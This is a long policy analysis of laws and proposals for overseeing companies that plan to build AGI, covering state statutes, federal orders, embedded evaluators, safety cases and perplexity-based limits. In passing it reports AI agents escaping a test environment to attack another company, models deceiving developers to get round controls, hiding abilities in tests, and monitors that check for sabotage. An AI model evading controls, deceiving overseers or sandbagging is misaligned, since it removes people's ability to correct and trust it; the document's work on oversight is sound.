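SB 53 makes a developer's own framework binding, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If the law had existed in 2023 and OpenAI had put its promise of computing power for superalignment research into such a framework, breaking the promise would have been illegal. But a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can also keep its most demanding promises in another document. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Two months later, it removed that policy's pledge to pause.

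SB 53 also protects people who haven't bought anything, whom consumer law largely leaves out. It bans frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" claims about the catastrophic risk their models pose or how they manage that risk. The state doesn't have to show that a claim affected a purchase, though a company has a defence if it made the claim in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The ban would cover a false claim in an AGI plan that tests had shown a model could not escape its developer's control, but not the plan itself or a forecast of AGI that mentioned no danger.

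The part of SB 53 most relevant to an AGI plan covers models that developers use internally. A large developer must describe how it handles the risk that such a model will get around human oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Officials may learn from these summaries how a company's automation of research is going, but the public won't, because the summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

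SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The Act requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These are mostly events that cause death, injury or catastrophic damage. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to get round its controls, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test of their hacking ability, so the company could have argued that it didn't have to report the attack. The state could have replied that nobody designed the test to produce an attack on another company.

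### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. The amendment also adopted California's revenue test.

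The amending bill, as introduced in the New York State Senate (2026), uses California's definition of a frontier developer, including the words "intends to use". It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also prohibits a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state "without having a current disclosure statement filed". The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The filing requirement is less demanding than a licence, because the developer only has to supply its name, addresses, main owners and contact details, not what it is trying to build. However, the office that administers the Act may consider additional reporting requirements, so New York might be able to ask about a company's aims without passing another law.

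Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely following the other two states' laws, with independent audits as its most notable addition. The version that the Illinois Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, leaves "intends to use" out of its definition of a frontier developer, which covers anyone who trains or starts to train a frontier model. The difference would matter mainly to a new developer partway through its first very large training run.

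The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but some of its duties, including the audit, don't begin until 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under the Senate's text, the duty to write and publish a safety framework also begins in 2028. From then on, a large developer must hire an auditor every year. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

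An auditor with this access could have found out whether OpenAI's superalignment team received the chips it was promised, if OpenAI had included that promise in its framework. But the auditor checks only whether a company follows its own framework and meets the Act's other requirements. A developer with a weak framework could pass easily, and the auditor doesn't have to judge whether building AGI is safe.

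### What Washington has done instead

In December 2025, President Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that set up a Justice Department group to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so only Congress or the courts can remove these duties. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", the Daily Herald reported.

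Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, set up voluntary federal oversight of "covered frontier models". The order does not license models or require approval before release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Steptoe's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Review* reports that the order left that term undefined and gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a process for setting the computing thresholds. The scheme therefore relied on computing power, even though it was voluntary and could have used any definition.

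On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. It applies to these companies because they signed it. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, signed it, but Microsoft and Safe Superintelligence, which both say they are building superintelligence, did not. The accord could still have some indirect legal force, because the FTC could treat a company's false claim to customers that it was complying as deceptive.

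The most developed federal bill is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company that released such a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Under the bill, a company becomes a developer when it takes steps to start a training run, slightly earlier than under the state laws.

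The bill also defines "artificial superintelligence", roughly as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, matches or exceeds people in most domains, and might improve itself in ways that escape human control. Most companies would call such a system AGI. The Department of Energy would have to develop options, including nationalisation, for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The definition doesn't affect which companies the bill covers, because that depends on computing power. No company would immediately gain or lose money when someone applied the definition, so the bill avoids most of the trouble that OpenAI and Microsoft had with their AGI clause.

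The Sanders and Casar bill would depend much more on a definition, because it would ban superintelligence permanently. Someone would have to decide whether the ban covered a system that didn't yet exist. Congress has already used the term AGI in one law, the defence authorisation act of December 2025, but that act puts the duty on the government. It requires the Pentagon to set up a committee to study advanced AI, including technologies that could lead to AGI.

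The Democrats' victory in November makes hearings and new bills likely, but it doesn't make a strict law likely soon. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Trump rejected new federal rules in September, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A testing requirement has a better chance than a ban because Hawley, a Republican, already supports required testing, and supporters might attach the requirement to a defence bill that the president wants to sign. The industry would probably ask for a federal law to override the state laws in return.

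### China

China's rules mostly apply once a company offers a service to the public. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require some public services to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, but exclude research that isn't available to people in mainland China. Separate rules on research ethics come closer to reviewing a plan, because they require an ethics review before some research begins. Certain projects also need a second review by outside experts, such as highly autonomous decision-making systems that could endanger people's safety or health. That category might include parts of an AGI project.

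Announcing a plan to build AGI is in line with Chinese government policy. In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a term that can mean either "general-purpose AI" or "AGI", and Beijing's city government soon published measures to promote it. When Alibaba said in 2025 that it was aiming for superintelligence, no published AI rule imposed a duty on it for saying so.

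### Three companies under the same laws

Suppose there are three companies. The first is a start-up that has announced it will build AGI but has no revenue and hasn't trained any models. The other two are developers that each have more than $500 million in revenue, sell their models in the United States and Europe, and have just begun training runs that will pass 10^26 operations. One of these developers has published a plan to build AGI, and the other has said nothing about its goals.

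| Rule | Start-up | Quiet developer | Outspoken developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Probably nothing until it planned a large run | Reports on training, security and tests | The same |
| EU AI Act | Nothing yet | Notice to the Commission; testing, risk assessment, security and incident reports | The same |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing | A published framework, summaries on internal use, incident reports | The same |
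| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Nothing | Similar duties, plus a disclosure statement | The same |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Nothing | Similar duties, but the framework only from 2028, along with yearly audits | The same |
| State bans on false statements about catastrophic risk | Not covered | Covered, but has said little that could be false | Covered, including what its AGI plan says about danger |
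| White House Accord | Only if it signs | Only if it signs | Only if it signs |
| Consumer and securities law | Must not mislead customers or investors | The same | The same, with more statements to defend |

AI laws place no extra duties on a developer for openly aiming to build AGI. It faces more legal risk than a developer that keeps the same goal private only because it has made more statements that could turn out to be false or misleading. That gives companies a small reason to say less about danger, but staying quiet about the goal doesn't exempt them from any reporting the AI laws require.

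The start-up's position is reasonable while it has no computing power. It would become a problem if the company raised several billion dollars and trained a very large model without selling anything, because it might then have fewer duties than a company selling chatbots. A company that planned to sell nothing before superintelligence, as Safe Superintelligence did at its launch, could train a model with far more than 10^26 operations and still have too little revenue to count as a large frontier developer in any of the three states. In California it would have to report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but SB 53's fines apply only to large developers. It would not have to provide a safety framework or summaries on internal use, and it would not need a transparency report until it released a model. In Europe it could argue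 that it had put nothing on the market.

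## What further disclosure or oversight would fit an AGI plan?

A company that trains very large models but sells nothing can avoid most duties under the new state laws, and none of the laws covers the years between announcing an AGI plan and preparing a large training run. A proposal to fill these gaps has to specify what triggers a duty, what the company must reveal or do, who receives the information, who verifies it, and the penalty for false or missing information. Most proposals describe the information in detail but are much vaguer about verification and penalties.

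### What a company could disclose

In October 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball published an early set of transparency proposals in *Time*. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI that year because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly around the time of AGI. Ball, a policy researcher, had opposed a California bill on AI safety. They disagreed about how dangerous AI was but agreed that developers should:

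- tell the public when they first observe a major new capability, even in a model they haven't released
- publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow
- publish their safety cases, so that outside experts can criticise them
- let employees report dangerous practices without losing their jobs.

California later adopted parts of this list, but only officials receive the summaries about models in internal use. When California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, he alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that number. If it is roughly right, a duty to report new capabilities and incidents promptly would have warned officials much earlier than the lawsuit did.

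Companies object that disclosure helps competitors and attackers. If a company reports that its model can now break into a certain kind of network, criminals learn what to try, and rivals may learn which research is working. But a company can usually report what a model can do without explaining how it trained the model, and can give officials the dangerous details in private. OpenAI has also chosen to publish some sensitive figures, such as its perplexity scores.

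Notice before a large training run would come earlier than a report on capabilities. The company would say how much computing power it planned to use, when training would start, what it expected the model to be able to do and how it would contain the model. Biden's Commerce Department proposed part of this in 2024. Amodei now wants to go further and require frontier companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

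Developers are bad at predicting what a model will be able to do, so the forecast in the notice might be guesswork. It would still be useful, because officials could compare it with the result. If a company expected a slightly better coding assistant and got a model that could break into banks' computer systems, officials would learn how well the company understood what it was building. After a few training runs, they would have a record of its forecasts.

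A company with an AGI plan could also publish a safety plan for AGI itself. Most published frameworks deal with the next model or two, even at companies whose chief executives expect AGI within a few years. Any such plan would be speculative, but Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends rough early commitments as something a company can try out and improve. He suggests that critics focus less on how rigorous a framework is and more on how often the company revises it and whether the company lists open questions and eventually resolves them. This is sensible advice for an AGI plan, provided the company shows what it changed. Zhu found that companies often don't show their changes.

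Whistleblower protection makes the other disclosures more reliable, because employees can compare what a company publishes with what they see at work. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report a crime or a regulatory violation, and careless AI research may be neither. Employees also risk being fired for what they share. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Outsiders can't tell whether that was fair. A legal right to take concerns to a named government office would at least make clear what employees may share and with whom, and would protect trade secrets better than a leak to a newspaper.

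### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, proposed a different trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). They argue that rules for frontier AI should apply to certain large companies because of what those companies are and do, rather than to individual models or uses. The trigger could be a very large annual budget for AI research and development.

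One argument for regulating AI developers as whole companies is that thresholds based on training compute become outdated quickly. Developers have learned to get better results by giving a model more time to reason after training, and by using large models to train small ones, so the computing power used to train a model is a less and less reliable guide to how dangerous it is. Another argument is that many risks come from how a company works. Thieves can steal its research, its staff can use an unreleased model carelessly, and several models that look harmless can do damage together. Financial regulators already supervise banks and insurers as whole firms, because an inspector who looked at one loan at a time could miss that the bank was about to fail. Rules about how people use AI, by contrast, can burden thousands of ordinary businesses that did not create the risk.

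The attack on Hugging Face resulted from a faulty enclosure and poor supervision at OpenAI, which supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach. Their approach also suits an AGI plan better than model-based rules do, because the plan belongs to a company and may outlast many of its models.

A rule based on spending would miss a small company until it grew, and such a company might build something dangerous cheaply. The Chinese developer DeepSeek said that the final training run for its V3 model in 2024 cost less than $6 million, not counting earlier research. Ball and Ramakrishnan's reasoning still works if small developers mostly reproduce what large ones did a year or so earlier, because officials watching the large companies would know what was coming. It fails if a small company makes the breakthrough first. A large company might also split itself up to get under the limit, though a law can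 prevent this by counting affiliates together, as California's does.

Anthropic combined the two kinds of trigger in a framework it published in June 2026. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the rules would apply to developers that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would cover a well-funded company with no sales. Small firms would have no new duties. Covered developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

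### Safety cases before training continues

In September 2026 OpenAI called for developers to make a safety case before continuing frontier training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use or next step. The developer has to persuade someone that continuing is safe, so uncertainty counts in favor of stopping.

Safety cases come from industries where accidents are rare and terrible. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to submit a safety case to a regulator. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, sorts the arguments an AI developer could make into four kinds: that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop the system from causing one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that credible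 AI advisers judge it safe.

For a developer that wants AGI, the easiest safety argument to make today is that its models are not capable enough to cause serious harm, but this argument will also be the first to fail as the models improve. The argument that controls will contain a model has already failed once, when OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment. The argument that a model is trustworthy depends on tests, and Anthropic has warned its investors that a model may recognise when it is being tested. Relying on AI advisers presumably raises the same doubts about the advisers.

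A strict regulator might reject every safety case for a system close to AGI. People who want to slow down may welcome that, while developers would call it a ban in practice. The opposite danger is that nobody questions a long safety case. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing 14 people. An official review found that its safety case had missed the hazard, partly because the people who wrote it assumed that an aircraft with a long record must be safe.

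The usual way to check a company's safety case, its argument that a model is safe, is to have someone else look for flaws in it. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposes that frontier developers agree on how to evaluate the next generation of models, and that they "red-team safety cases for them by the time they are first used". Rivals have the expertise and a motive to find mistakes, but they may go easy on an argument they will soon need to make themselves. Their review would also come too late to prevent any harm the model did during training.

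### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a company for long periods. In September, Amodei said their role is to verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how the company trains its models and the finished product. He compared them to bank supervisors, who sometimes sit alongside a bank's own staff.

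Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what was removed. Evaluators with less access, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

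On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's terms are the most fully described. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, testing whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

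The assessors' access falls well short of the employee-like access that Altman had promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that none of them has access to OpenAI's internal Slack. Apollo's staff can talk freely only with people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which could discourage employees from reporting problems. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

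A bigger shortcoming, which thezvi identifies, is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Checking this was the first task on Amodei's list, and it matters most for an AGI plan. Apollo might discover that a model had learned to deceive its developers, but its assessment doesn't cover whether a research team received the computing power it was promised.

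Both companies chose their evaluators. According to CNA, both had also sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. The numbers are small too. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. He has some evidence on his side. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recalls that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

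A law could address most of these complaints with existing methods. It could have an official choose the evaluators, have companies pay for them through a common fund, and require more evaluators for developers that spend more. Amodei now wants all frontier companies to be required to admit evaluators.

### A standards body paid for by the industry

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed an American body to test frontier models before release. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers under SEC supervision. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that developers would at first share models voluntarily for up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, models from any country would have to pass them before being released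 in the United States. Independent experts would hold most board seats, and start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

The Indian Express' *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years* adds that the body would test for cyber and biological risks and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to bypass its safety measures. Hassabis expects the industry to provide most of the money, because testing needs expensive staff and a lot of computing power, The Straits Times reports. In September OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. By the end of that month the planned body reportedly had a name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

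People who fear a cartel object that the largest developers would pay for the tests and help to design them. Hassabis told Axios that being designated a frontier laboratory would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset", which gives companies a reason to join and smaller competitors a reason to worry. The board's independent majority partly answers the objection. Copying FINRA's legal position would answer it better, because nearly all brokers that deal with the public have to join FINRA and the SEC can overrule its decisions. Without that legal position, companies could leave the standards body when they disliked a result.

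Legal backing doesn't help much if the tests take too long. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposal for compulsory testing by CAISI, the federal AI testing centre. Under that plan, CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests weren't finished by a deadline. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish in time. Hassabis's 30-day period could have the same problem unless an unfinished test delays the release.

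His proposal is also better suited to overseeing a product than a plan, because the body would see a model shortly before customers do. That is too late if the danger comes from training the model or using it inside the company. Amodei would let regulators block training and internal use as well as release.

### Limits measured by perplexity

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence that rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki had suggested this measure eight days earlier.

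Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and give a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities a model gave to the tokens that actually came next in a real text. If the model gave three such tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, the same as if each had been given 1/4. The typical probability is therefore 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. This means that, on average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

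OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number. The last two columns of the table convert its scores, assuming it used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major mathematical results | About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
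| The range where Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | About 50% |

Small changes in score accompany enormous changes in the models' abilities. Pachocki stresses that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, and he doesn't know what to expect in the next range of scores.

He wants developers to agree on a score that none will exceed until they can understand and monitor AI better. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Altman and Brockman also say that the test for passing the first threshold should be whether people can still monitor the models.

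A perplexity limit has an advantage over a capability limit because developers can forecast perplexity. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final score on this kind of measure from much smaller training runs. A company could therefore know before starting a run that the model would cross the limit. A perplexity limit also accounts for better training methods, which a limit on computing power does not.

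The objections to using perplexity this way are serious, and Pachocki lists several himself. Perplexity mostly measures pretraining and doesn't fall when a model learns to reason at length before answering. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post on the blog thezvi, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, though they were released almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in between.

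Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, as Microsoft's AI chief objected, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Suppose one model splits a phrase into four tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, while another splits it into two and gives each 1/4. Both give the whole phrase a probability of 1/16, so they predict it equally well, but the first has a perplexity of 2 and the second 4. Calculating perplexity per character instead of per token solves this, but the choice of text remains a problem, because OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code, which outsiders don't have.

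A developer that wanted to stay under a limit could cheat by training on less of the kinds of text in the test. An outside body could make this harder by keeping a varied collection of test texts secret and having embedded evaluators run the test. The company could still stop pretraining just short of the limit and use all its chips for later training. This is presumably why OpenAI wants to use perplexity "alongside other evaluations", but it hasn't said which ones or how much they would count.

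Perplexity also doesn't measure how a model's ability compares with people's, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even quite small language models of the time predicted the next token better than people did. AI passed human ability on this measure years ago, so someone would have to choose the limit on other grounds.

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman's post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to a developer that didn't. Without these details, the proposal has no specific terms a company could break. It also gives companies no reason to comply, since the first to cross an agreed limit would gain a lead over those that stopped. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto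 puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the post assigns no particular role to governments.

Amodei's essay of the same day is more definite about who should decide. He wants a qualified government agency to set capability thresholds that developers can't pass without matching improvements in safety, but he hasn't proposed a first threshold either. He does suggest that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days, so it seems unwilling to wait that long unless its rivals have to as well.

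Some people think all of this is too weak. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill to ban superintelligence, wrote in response to Amodei's essay that "laws are better" than blog posts, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, also wants slower development. Its *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when anyone in a country may develop AI above a given level of capability, and suggests that America might begin with its own companies before an international agreement exists.

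### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Trigger | Content | Recipient | Verification | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Ball's disclosures | For capability reports, a major new capability | Capabilities, training goals, safety cases | The public | Outside experts and whistleblowers | Left open |
| Notice before training | A planned run above a set size | Size, date, expected abilities, safeguards | A government agency | Chip and electricity records | Depends on the law |
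| Company-based rules | A very large research budget | Safety and security across the company | A regulator | Inspection | Depends on the law |
| Anthropic's framework | Training compute, plus revenue or research spending | Risk reports, tests, incidents | The public and an agency | An independent evaluator | The agency can block a model |
| Safety cases | The next stage of training | An argument that it is safe to go on | Reviewers | Attempts to refute the argument | No further training, if someone can enforce that |
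| Embedded evaluators | The company's own pledge | Access to systems and staff | The evaluators, then the public | The evaluators' own work | Bad publicity |
| Hassabis's standards body | A planned release | The model itself, for up to 30 days | The body | The body's tests | At first none, later no release |
| Perplexity limits | Reaching an agreed score | Proof of adequate safeguards | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

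None of these proposals uses an announcement as its trigger. The people who wrote them include several of AGI's most prominent promoters and some of its strongest critics, and all of them chose something easier to measure.

### A one-page disclosure

The proposals leave out a simple document in which a company explains its plan. This example is for an imaginary frontier developer called Larkfield, and its figures are invented.

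| Item | What Larkfield writes | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | By AGI we mean a system that completes 90 per cent of a published list of 1,000 office and research tasks, unaided, at least as well as the median professional. | Anyone with access to the system |
| Milestones | Our goal is a system that can carry out a month-long research project by June 2028. Our research leaders put the chance at 40 per cent. | Anyone can check the date; only insiders can check the estimate |
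| Resources | We will spend $6 billion next year. Our next large run will use about 5 × 10^26 operations and start in March. Safety research will get 10 per cent of our computing power. | Outsiders can estimate the total from chips and electricity, but not the share for safety |
| Expected risks | Our models may hide abilities during tests, attack outside systems or help someone steal their weights. We have had three such incidents this year. | Outsiders can check incidents that reached other people's systems |
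| Stopping conditions | We will stop a run within 24 hours if our monitors miss more than one in 20 planted acts of sabotage, or if an agent gets outside its permitted network. We will restart only when our evaluator agrees in writing. | An embedded evaluator |
| Who verifies | A state agency chooses our evaluator, which has 30 people here and can publish without our approval. | Anyone, by asking the agency or the evaluator |
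| Changes | We will publish any change within 14 days, showing the old and new wording and giving our reasons. | Anyone who kept the old version |

The item on resources is relatively easy to check. Suppose Larkfield's data centre holds 200,000 H100 chips, each able to perform about 10^15 operations a second, and that real training reaches 40 per cent of that speed. Together, the chips would perform 8 × 10^19 useful operations a second and complete the run Larkfield describes in about 72 days. If the data centre draws full power all year, it has enough capacity for five such runs, and a regulator can ask how Larkfield used the capacity left after the one it described. Larkfield may have used it to serve customers, which its records would show.

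Outsiders can't check the two items that matter most for safety: the share of computing power that goes to safety research and the stopping conditions. OpenAI did not give its superalignment team the computing power it had promised. An evaluator with access to the systems that assign chips to projects could check the share in an afternoon. The evaluator could also test the stopping conditions by planting acts of sabotage and counting how many the monitors caught.

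Larkfield should be freer to change its milestone than its stopping conditions. Britain's Takeover Code already separates undertakings from statements of intention, and the same distinction works here. The milestone is an intention, so Larkfield can miss it or drop it if it explains why. The stopping conditions should be an undertaking, so that Larkfield can't rewrite them in the week a monitor fails. If it could, the public would learn of the change from the 14-day notice only after the run had continued.

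Competitors could work out most of the page for themselves. The exceptions are the size of the next run and the details of the incidents, and there Larkfield could give exact figures to the agency and publish a range. A small company could easily write the page but couldn't afford 30 resident evaluators, so that item should apply only above a high level of spending. A large developer with no AGI plan would fill in the same page and state what it is trying to build instead of AGI.

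A company could game the definition more easily than any other item. Larkfield could train its models on the 1,000 published tasks and announce AGI, or choose tasks so hard that it never had to announce it. Replacing some of the tasks each year with ones the company hasn't seen would help with the first problem. Choosing tasks that are too hard matters less, because nothing else on the page depends on whether Larkfield has reached AGI. For example, it has to stop when its monitors fail, whether or not it calls the system AGI.
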